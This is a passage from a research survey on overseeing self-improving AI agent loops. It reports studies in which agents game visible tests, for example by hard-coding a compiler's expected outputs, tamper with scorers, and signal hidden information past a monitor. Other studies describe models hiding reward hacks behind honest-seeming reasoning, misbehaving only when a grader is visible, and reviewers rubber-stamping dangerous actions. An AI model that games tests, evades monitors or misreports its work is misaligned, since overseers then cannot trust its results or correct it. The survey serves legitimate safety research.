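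They can also raise the threshold. To keep the chance of accepting at least one of 100 useless edits at about 5%, each test can have a false-positive rate of only 0.05%, which requires a gain of 3.29 standard deviations. With 100 tickets per test, the threshold is about 16.5 points, and change A would probably fail. With 400 tickets, the noise halves, the threshold drops to about 8.2 points, and change A would probably pass.

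Cai and colleagues mention two systems that address parts of this problem. SGM, the "statistical Gödel machine", controls the risk of adopting harmful changes across repeated tests. PACE tests one candidate at a time and lets operators check the result as data arrives without raising the error rate.

### Visible and held-out scores

Optimisation runs show how far a visible score can drift from the result the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, gave three language models 100 steps to improve code. On 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agents saw how fast a piece of graphics-processor code ran by itself, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw results for some test cases and the researchers used all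 of them.

In 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the real one did not. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between the visible and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The paper calls all these cases reward hacking, which is too broad. A piece of code can run faster without any cheating and still be too small a part of the whole to speed up training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training, warns that a solution can fail hidden tests without having cheated. The opposite error occurred in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, where some incorrect solutions passed even the held-out tests.

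The researchers also had the agent review its own history for signs of hacking. A review after each visible improvement cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on Kernel-Bench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench, so self-review is a poor substitute for an independent test.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints this study and adds 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected a later version that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table and looked them up. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

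Showing the agents additional tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database task but widened it by 25 points for the compiler task.

Rules learned from one set of tasks may also fail to help on others, even if the loop has not gamed a test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into three groups. The loop learned from 45 tasks and used 10 others to choose its best harness. On the remaining 34, the average success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after the loop's changes.

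The loop had looked much better when it searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks. Its success rate rose from 67.6% to 79.0%, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. But five attempts with the original harness reached 82.0%, so the extra attempts could account for the whole gain. The searches were short, and each of the 34 test tasks accounted for about 3 percentage points of the success rate, so the experiment could have missed a small real improvement.

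Wang and colleagues did find a large benefit in games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover how each game works by playing it, letting the harness evolve raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5. The loop adapted to each game separately, so the rules it stored for one game didn't need to work in others.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed changes to an agent's harness on two sets of tasks. The agent sees its failures on one set, called held-in, and proposes changes. The loop then counts how many tasks each changed version passes on the held-in set and on a held-out set whose records the agent never sees. It accepts a change only if neither count falls and at least one rises. If it accepts several changes, it merges them.

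All nine final harnesses, one for each pairing of three models with three benchmarks, did better on both sets. The largest held-out gain was from 41.1% to 77.8%, for GLM-5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps. A gain that large on 90 tasks is unlikely to be luck. The smallest held-out gain, from 48.5% to 50.0%, was one extra success in 66 attempts.

The loop uses the held-out set to decide which changes to keep, so that set isn't an independent test. The rule rejects any change that lowers the held-out score, so some of the measured improvement comes from selection. An edit with no effect has roughly an even chance of scoring lower on each of the two sets, so about a quarter of such edits would pass. Repeating each test more times would not change that share, but it would make seriously harmful edits less likely to pass. An independent estimate needs a third set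 that the loop never uses, like the 34 tasks in the Terminal-Bench experiment.

### Losses that pass the test

Small losses can add up if each test compares a change only with the version just before it. Suppose each of 50 accepted changes lowers the true success rate by half a point, too little for a single test to detect. The agent ends up 25 points worse even though it passed every test. MCVL's guarantee has the same weakness because it limits the loss from one decision at a time. Also testing each candidate against a fixed early version would expose the decline, provided the score measures what the agent is losing.

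Requiring a positive margin of improvement at every step also helps. Under the assumptions of Cai and colleagues, the guaranteed gains add up over many changes, so the average score should rise. But an acceptable average can still include a complete loss for a small group. If the overall success rate on previously solved tickets is allowed to fall by 2 points, a change can make the system fail every ticket from a group that makes up 2% of them. The operators would need a separate limit for that group, and enough test tickets from it to enforce the limit.

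Behaviour can also change in ways that no test measures. Reward hacking happened to decline in the lineage from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, but the same kind of selection could have let it rise without any test failing.

Zhao and colleagues give a clearer example of an untested fault. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed an established suite of more than 900 C programs. That suite checked only that valid programs worked. The SpecBench suite also included 61 tests with deliberate mistakes, which a correct compiler should reject with an error. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid SpecBench programs that combined features, but it also accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two.

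## Human review of rule changes

Someone reading the compiler's established test suite might have noticed that it contained no invalid programs. Human reviewers can catch faults that a test's designers never thought to measure, if they see the right evidence and have time to use it.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose the loop submits change C for human approval. The change makes the support desk's scorer count any reply as a solution. The request shows one altered line of code and gives a plausible reason, that some solved tickets stay open by mistake. If the request also listed the tickets whose results change, the reviewer would see that 45 went from unsolved to solved with no change in the agent's replies. Opening three or four of them would be enough to find customers who still had their problem.

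A useful request therefore has five parts.

| Part | What it would contain for change C |
|---|---|
| Difference between the old and new rule | A ticket now counts as solved if it has a reply, whatever its status |
| Reason offered | Some solved tickets stay open by mistake |
| Cases whose outcome changes | The 45 tickets, with the customers' messages and the agent's replies |
| Effect on held-out cases | How often each version of the scorer agrees with trusted answers on tickets the loop has never seen |
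| Way to revert | The old scorer, and a list of scores to recompute if the new one proves wrong |

The list of changed cases probably saves the most time. Change B closes 20 unsolved tickets out of 100. A reviewer who opens five of the 100 at random has about a 32% chance of missing all 20, while any ticket from the list shows the fault.

Approval prompts in today's agents often leave out information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. In a learning loop, a small edit to a helper function may look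 harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the scorer also calls that function.

The same paper cites work on "approval laundering", in which the system executes a different action from the one the user approved. A harness can guard against this by storing a hash of the approved version and installing only a version that matches it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, found that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help a reviewer decide how carefully to check a request.

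### Which changes to send to a person

If a loop proposes 1,000 edits and a careful review of each takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take 250 hours. Every kind of change would be checked, but few organisations would pay for that much review, and the reviewers would become less attentive.

Reviewing only changes to judging rules and change rules takes far less time. If 40 of the 1,000 edits are of this kind, the review takes 10 hours. But the operators must first separate those rules from the rest. In Iacob and colleagues' system, this policy would have sent most patches to a person, because the working agent and its reviewer shared so much code. It would also let the refund habit through without review, because that habit is a working rule.

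A person can review a random sample of edits to estimate how common tampering is. If 50 of the 1,000 edits tamper with the score and the person reviews 100, the sample will contain about five of the 50, leaving about 45 in place, but it has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one. Finding five in 100 would put the true rate between roughly 2% and 11%, assuming the reviewer recognises tampering when it is there.

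### A range of changes approved in advance

Reviewers can also approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without submitting a new marketing application for each.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing submission. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

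The idea dates from a 2019 FDA white paper, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). The agency issued its guidance in December 2024. The National Law Review reports that the FDA published the current version on August 18, 2025, and the FDA's website marks that version as final.

A plan for the support desk might let the loop reword its help notes, require each new wording to pass a fixed test on 400 fresh tickets, and list the main risk, such as notes that encourage refunds. An edit to the scorer would fall outside the plan and need its own review. Because the plan is itself a rule about changes, the loop must not be able to edit it. The plan works best for changes that people can describe in advance, which excludes many of the inventive changes that make a loop worth running.

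Advance approval saves work only if people are willing to commit to it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action individually, a second had an automated reviewer check the actions, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

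The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so participants still had to make most decisions during the day. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more excessive actions. Engineers reviewing a scorer may also behave differently. Still, if a plan marks most changes "ask", reviewers have to prepare the plan and then decide most changes case by case anyway.

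### Letting an auditor choose what people read

Another way to save time is to have a model screen the edits and send only suspicious ones to a person. GPT 5.6 Luna, the auditor that Wang and colleagues used on real records, found 74.9% of planted faults and flagged 6.3% of planted harmless edits. Assume that 50 of 1,000 edits tamper with the score. Luna would then flag

0.749 × 50 ≈ 37 tampered edits and 0.063 × 950 ≈ 60 harmless ones.

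A person who reads only the 97 flagged edits out of 1,000 would need about 24 hours, at 15 minutes per edit. Roughly 38% of the flagged edits would be tampered with. The person would miss about 13 other tampered edits, or about 1.4% of the 903 edits without a flag.

Other auditors from the same benchmark offer different compromises.

| Auditor | Tampered edits flagged | Harmless edits flagged | Tampered edits missed | Share of flags that are right |
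|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 37 | 60 | 13 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 89 | 8 | 32% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 43 | 88 | 7 | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 42 | 771 | 8 | 5% |

The results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of edits that are tampering. The 5% used here is an assumption. If 1% of edits were tampering, about 11% of Luna's flags would be right, and if 20% were, about 75% of the flags would be right.

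The audit of real systems doesn't establish how often edits are tampered with. Luna flagged 84.6% of rounds in ADAS, but its score on planted faults implies that it would flag only 74.9% if each round contained a single edit and every edit were tampered with. Either rounds contain several suspicious edits or Luna flags real edits more readily than planted ones, in which case reviewers would have more to read than this calculation suggests. Operators could measure the rate of tampering by having people carefully review a random sample of edits, including unflagged ones.

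### Reviewers who stop looking

The calculation so far assumes that a person who reads a tampered edit will reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes this doubtful. It reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

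Anthropic published these results to support making its automated check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most prompts probably deserve approval. They reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that people engage when decisions are infrequent and they can see what they are deciding.

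Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Other users turn the prompts off. In 80 of the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Asking for more approvals can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Its example is a reviewer who reads five requests carefully but, after 300 routine approvals, approves a malicious one without scrutiny. The rates from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough estimate of the effect on a loop. A tired reviewer who works through all 1,000 edits and rejects 5% of the tampered ones would stop two or three of the 50. If the same person read only Luna's 97 flagged edits, in short sessions,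 and rejected 17% of the tampered ones, they would stop about six.

Both results are poor. A reviewer with 15 minutes and a list of changed cases could probably achieve better rates than those for permission prompts, but no experiment described here measured that.

### Criteria that change during grading

Attentive reviewers may still change their minds about what counts as good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners built automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and a tool chose checks that agreed with their grades.

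In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer. Two first required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing what the model usually produced, they wanted to require only that most were. Several went back to change earlier grades. One gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent.

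People also disagreed about what a criterion meant. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which searched for the hashtag character and suited only the second participant.

The study is small and qualitative, but the problem it describes is hard to avoid. A judging rule written before anyone has seen the loop's output will probably need changes, so banning them would preserve early mistakes. But a reviewer who relaxes a criterion to fit the model's usual output may be lowering the standard without noticing. On the support desk, a reviewer who has read 200 polite replies that solve nothing might start to treat politeness as the goal. Regrading a few old tickets under the new criterion, without seeing the original grades, would help show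 whether the new criterion is clearer or just easier to meet.

### When approval becomes the target

If a loop keeps the changes that reviewers approve, approval is part of its score, and the loop can game it like any other measure. Suppose a reviewer rejects a tampering edit 90% of the time, and the loop submits 20 differently worded versions. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This can happen without any intent to evade review. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal, because this often helps them finish legitimate work.

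Showing reviewers the earlier rejected versions would reduce this risk. But if the model that writes the proposals also learns from the reviewers' decisions, it may learn to write persuasive reasons for bad changes. Two training methods are designed to limit what an agent can gain by influencing its feedback.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action an agent takes from the action it receives feedback on. In each situation s, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, k. It then updates its parameters θ by

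θ ← θ + α(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s),

where δ is the supervisor's true approval of k, c is whatever amount tampering has added to the recorded feedback, and α sets the size of the update. The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely.

Suppose an agent works half the time and otherwise presses a button that adds 10 to the recorded rating. The supervisor rates working 1 and pressing 0. With ordinary feedback, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled feedback, half the ratings for each action include the extra 10, so working averages 6 and pressing averages 5. Working keeps the same 1-point lead it would have without tampering.

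Uesato and colleagues prove that extra feedback cancels out of the average update if its amount doesn't depend on the question. This doesn't hold for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for questions about those same actions. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic worked much like this, and so would a stored note with an instruction for an automated reviewer to trust similar notes.

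The method was tested in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counts as tampering if the recorded feedback differs from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 78% | 1.0 |
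| Recorded reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. Much of the improvement came from using approval of single actions, which gives the agent no reason to work toward a later chance to tamper. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by at least half.

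The second row shows the risk of using a reviewer as a training signal. Uesato and colleagues' detector stopped 98% of episodes when they tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

In this experiment, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval over roughly 100 million steps for most agents, and no person took part. People might find it harder to judge actions that the agent doesn't carry out than ones it does.

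A learning loop may not need the full method. Uesato and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme, in which a person rates each proposed action before the agent takes it. They call this impractical because an agent may act many times a second, but it could work for a loop that changes its judging rules a few times a week. A change reviewed before it takes effect can't corrupt its own review, but an earlier change could, for example by altering the tool that shows reviewers the difference between versions.

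### MONA and approval based on forecasts

Some hacks take several steps, such as weakening a test and later exploiting it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for the first step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training with MONA favours the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Rewards that actually arrive later don't count, so weakening a test earns nothing unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

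In the experiment closest to a learning loop, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass, so its recorded reward was high but its code did badly on held-out tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the model's recorded reward was lower but its code was better. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve.

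A second experiment shows why reading a change may not be enough. A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised this. The model trained with MONA did not learn to signal nationality.

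The protection depends on the basis for approval. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of passing the summary to a frozen copy of the decision model. The hidden signals returned, because the summary's tone influenced that copy too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced a third experiment, in which an agent on a grid blocks a camera to collect a reward twice. The paper also began testing approval learned from data.

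Reviewers of rule changes need to see held-out results but shouldn't approve a change merely because those results are good. One compromise is for the reviewer to first decide whether the change makes sense, and to reject it if it doesn't, even if it scored well. If the change does make sense, the reviewer can still reject it for poor results. The results still have some influence on the loop, because it can learn which sensible-looking changes pass the test.

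MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify its drawbacks, and recommended closer monitoring first.

### How much review a loop can afford

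The strongest evidence that human review can't keep pace with AI-written code comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which studied a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of proposed code changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review rather than by reviewing faster. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

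Automated reviewers don't necessarily make it easier for people to keep up with reviews. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up, although those under the most pressure may have been the most likely to adopt it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes the problem to how developers build agents, since they measure speed, accuracy and throughput but treat human oversight as a separate matter.

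These findings are a good argument against reviewing every change, but a much weaker one against reviewing only a few kinds, because a loop doesn't have to change its judging rules as often as its prompts. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for instance, replaces its evaluator only at set points, which grow further apart. Operators can limit such changes to the number that people have time to review.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 edits affect judging rules or change rules, and each gets a full hour of review. Luna's 97 flagged edits take another 24 hours, and a random sample of 40 others takes 10. The total is about 44 hours instead of 250. The random sample is included because some harmful working rules, such as the refund habit, don't change the scorer and may never be flagged. This estimate also assumes that people can read the rules, so it doesn't cover rules stored as model parameters.

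Requests to change the scorer can wait if they pile up. The loop can keep improving its working rules under the old scorer, and a delayed improvement usually does less harm than a bad scorer that has already been used to select several generations of agents. Human reviewers did poorly in Anthropic's experiment, but Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

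## Rules stored in forms people cannot read

A person can approve a rule change only after working out what the rule does. Many loops store rules in forms that make this hard or impossible. A stored rule is opaque if a reviewer can't work out its content or its effect by reading it. Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the obvious example, but the effect of a plain English sentence can be opaque too.

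### One rule in five forms

Suppose the support desk must escalate every refund above 100 dollars to a person. The loop could store this rule in any of five forms.

| Form | What an edit looks like | Comparison with the old version | Removing this rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | A changed word or amount | Line by line | Delete the sentence |
| Code | A changed condition | Line by line, or by running both versions | Delete the condition |
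| Machine-optimised shorthand | Some odd-looking tokens replace others | Shows which tokens changed, but not what they do | By trial and error, since a token may serve several rules |
| Learned vector | Thousands of numbers shift | Shows how far they moved, but not what that means | Easy if the vector holds only this rule |
| Model weights | Millions or billions of numbers shift | As for the vector | No dependable general method |

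A learned vector that replaces a 20-token prompt might contain 20 × 1,280 = 25,600 numbers. A reviewer could list every number that changed and still not know whether the limit had moved from 100 dollars to 1,000. A hash check would detect the edit in any of the five forms, but it wouldn't reveal the new limit either.

Operators can make changes to weights easier to undo by storing them separately. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses

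W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where the rank r sets the size of the update and α its strength. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-8 update contains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Deleting B and A restores the old model exactly, but it also deletes everything else the model learned in that round of training.

Rules in weights also affect one another. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and his co-authors trained a model to give the 19th-century names of birds. The model then behaved like a person of that period on other topics too, asserting, for example, that a woman's place is in the home. Training the refund rule into a model could likewise change how it handles tickets unrelated to refunds.

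Model weights don't keep different pieces of knowledge separate, so some researchers try to build in that separation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists one method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of parameters that developers can remove, and another that puts it in modules they can switch off. Both require developers to decide in advance what to isolate, so they offer little help when a learning loop picks up an unexpected shortcut.

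### Learned vectors that read as something else

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Prompt tuning trains a prompt's embeddings directly instead of writing the prompt as text, and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest way to read the result is to replace each trained embedding with the token whose embedding is nearest.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far this reading can mislead. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, to do one task while staying close to a text about something else. The training minimised

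ℓ(p) + γ × ‖p − E(text)‖² / L,

where ℓ(p) is the error of prompt p on the task, E(text) holds the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and γ sets how strongly the text pulls on the prompt. The researchers used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. In their illustration, a prompt that classifies the sentiment of a review reads as an instruction to flip the sentiment.

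| Task | Accuracy without a chosen text | Accuracy with one | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer required | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that only one word differs. A loop could therefore store a vector that reads almost exactly like the approved refund rule but performs a different task, with a loss of one or two points of accuracy. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker for very short texts, where the overlap stayed below 60% with four tokens.

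Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their results don't indicate how often ordinary training produces them. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that ordinary training more often produces a vector whose nearest words are gibberish. When researchers gave the model those words instead of the vector, the whole performance gain disappeared, so the words didn't capture whatever made the vector work.

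Later translation methods are more sophisticated but still unreliable. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) discusses InSPEcT, which gets a model to describe a learned prompt in words. It requires choosing a pair of the model's layers, and most pairs produce nonsense, so a 32-layer model requires a search through 1,024 pairs. The paper explores training a separate translator model instead.

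### Text that a search has made unreadable

Rules stored as text can also become unreadable. PromptQuine, the system in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), is a small learning loop that copies a prompt, deletes random tokens and keeps the copies that score best. It starts from clear worked examples and often ends with ungrammatical fragments that match or beat the results of leading prompt optimisers on several tasks. The loop was not designed to produce unreadable prompts, but its score did not reward readability.

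Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect as ordinary ones. They measured the difference between two prompts by sampling responses d to the original and averaging

log P(d | original) − log P(d | replacement).

This average distance is zero if each response is equally likely under both prompts, and it grows as the prompts' effects diverge. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from 100 sample responses, proposed a question about aerating soil in a garden, at a distance of 19.4. The garbled prompt was closer in effect to the original, although a reviewer would choose GPT-4's. Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess found a closer prompt 92% of the time.

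Cleaning up a garbled prompt by hand is risky. When Melamed and colleagues replaced randomly chosen tokens, garbled prompts lost more effectiveness than natural ones, so even the strangest fragments seem to contribute.

Software can at least flag this kind of text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that machine-optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that a small set of the model's internal activations clearly distinguishes them from natural language. An acceptance test could use these differences to reject shorthand, but it wouldn't reveal what the shorthand does.

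It would also miss instructions that are fluent but misleading. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that used vocabulary from the task. Their loop tested 24 prompts, kept the best five as seeds for new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. On seven benchmarks, the selected prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's average accuracy to 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for an optimiser that was allowed to describe the task. The three smaller models gained less or nothing over their best baselines.

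The same search could produce prompts with an undesirable effect. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, directly instructing OLMo-3-7B to pick the first answer worked 24% of the time. A prompt about coming first, which never mentioned the answers, worked 74% of the time. More specific control was harder. Direct instructions got Qwen3.5-27B to produce a prime number 66% of the time, while unrelated prompts did so only 15% of the time. A hidden refund limit of exactly 100 dollars would probably be closer to the prime number case.

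### Traits carried by unrelated data

If a loop trains its agent on stored examples, the examples are part of the rule store, but a reviewer may not be able to find a bad rule by reading them. Subliminal learning is one such case. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for instance, and had it continue random sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

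*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the teacher and student have to share a base model for a trait to transfer. The transfer depends mainly on a few positions in the data, where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly prevents it. The student may also acquire a trait that nobody thought to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can shift a student more strongly towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own.

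Subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number sequences while varying the LoRA rank. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but a preference for dolphins never passed on. The effect faded at higher ranks and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation.

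The title is slightly stronger than the experiments justify. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that training works, so it may not use LoRA. LoRA is also common in practice, so even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it could still matter for a loop that trains its own agent cheaply.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a route that matters more for loops because it requires only a score. Their student model writes lists of invented words or numbers. A judge, built from the same base model but with a preference for one animal, scores each list by how likely it would have been to write that list itself. The student never sees the judge's text or instructions. Training compares each list with seven others for the same prompt, so anything that raises all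 eight scores equally cancels out, and a slight preference can still affect the ranking.

The preference showed up in superficial features, with judges favouring numbers of a certain size and invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. After 80 updates, the student's own preference had moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable settings, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges, the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer from judges built on another family of models.

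These effects are small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's choice of animal hardly changed. The judge may also be passing on an association with a word rather than an attitude. Across six settings, transfer occurred in five when judges were told to love the animal, in three when they were told to hate it, and in two when their instructions mentioned it neutrally. But Kim and Choi found that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also affect a student's answers. A judging rule can therefore change the working rules in ways that no reviewer would find by reading the student's training data.

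### Reward hacking stored in weights

If a loop trains its agent on scores, a successful exploit becomes part of the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack their rewards in its own training environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

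The models trained on programming problems whose tests had three weaknesses. A model could redefine "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, exit before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". In one setting, the prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them in most training configurations.

The wider damage was inconsistent. In the four runs the researchers singled out as the worst in that setting, misaligned behaviour averaged only 4.0% to 6.4%, but one model framed a colleague in 27% of the trials testing for this. In another setting, the models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. For two of the four, reading the documents raised the misalignment rate before any training on rewards, so some of the later misbehaviour may not have come from hacking.

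Golechha and colleagues also found that a model's written reasoning can hide a learned rule. When training penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, the model learned to hack while describing an honest attempt to solve the problem. A reviewer who relied on its explanations would have approved the work.

A later Anthropic study, by Qi and colleagues (August 2026), linked the bad behaviour to the presence of a grader. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated in many graded tasks, including a simulation of the conditions that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. In ordinary conversation it was no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. It did these things only when a grader was clearly visible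 and the prompt included a notice that its work would be graded.

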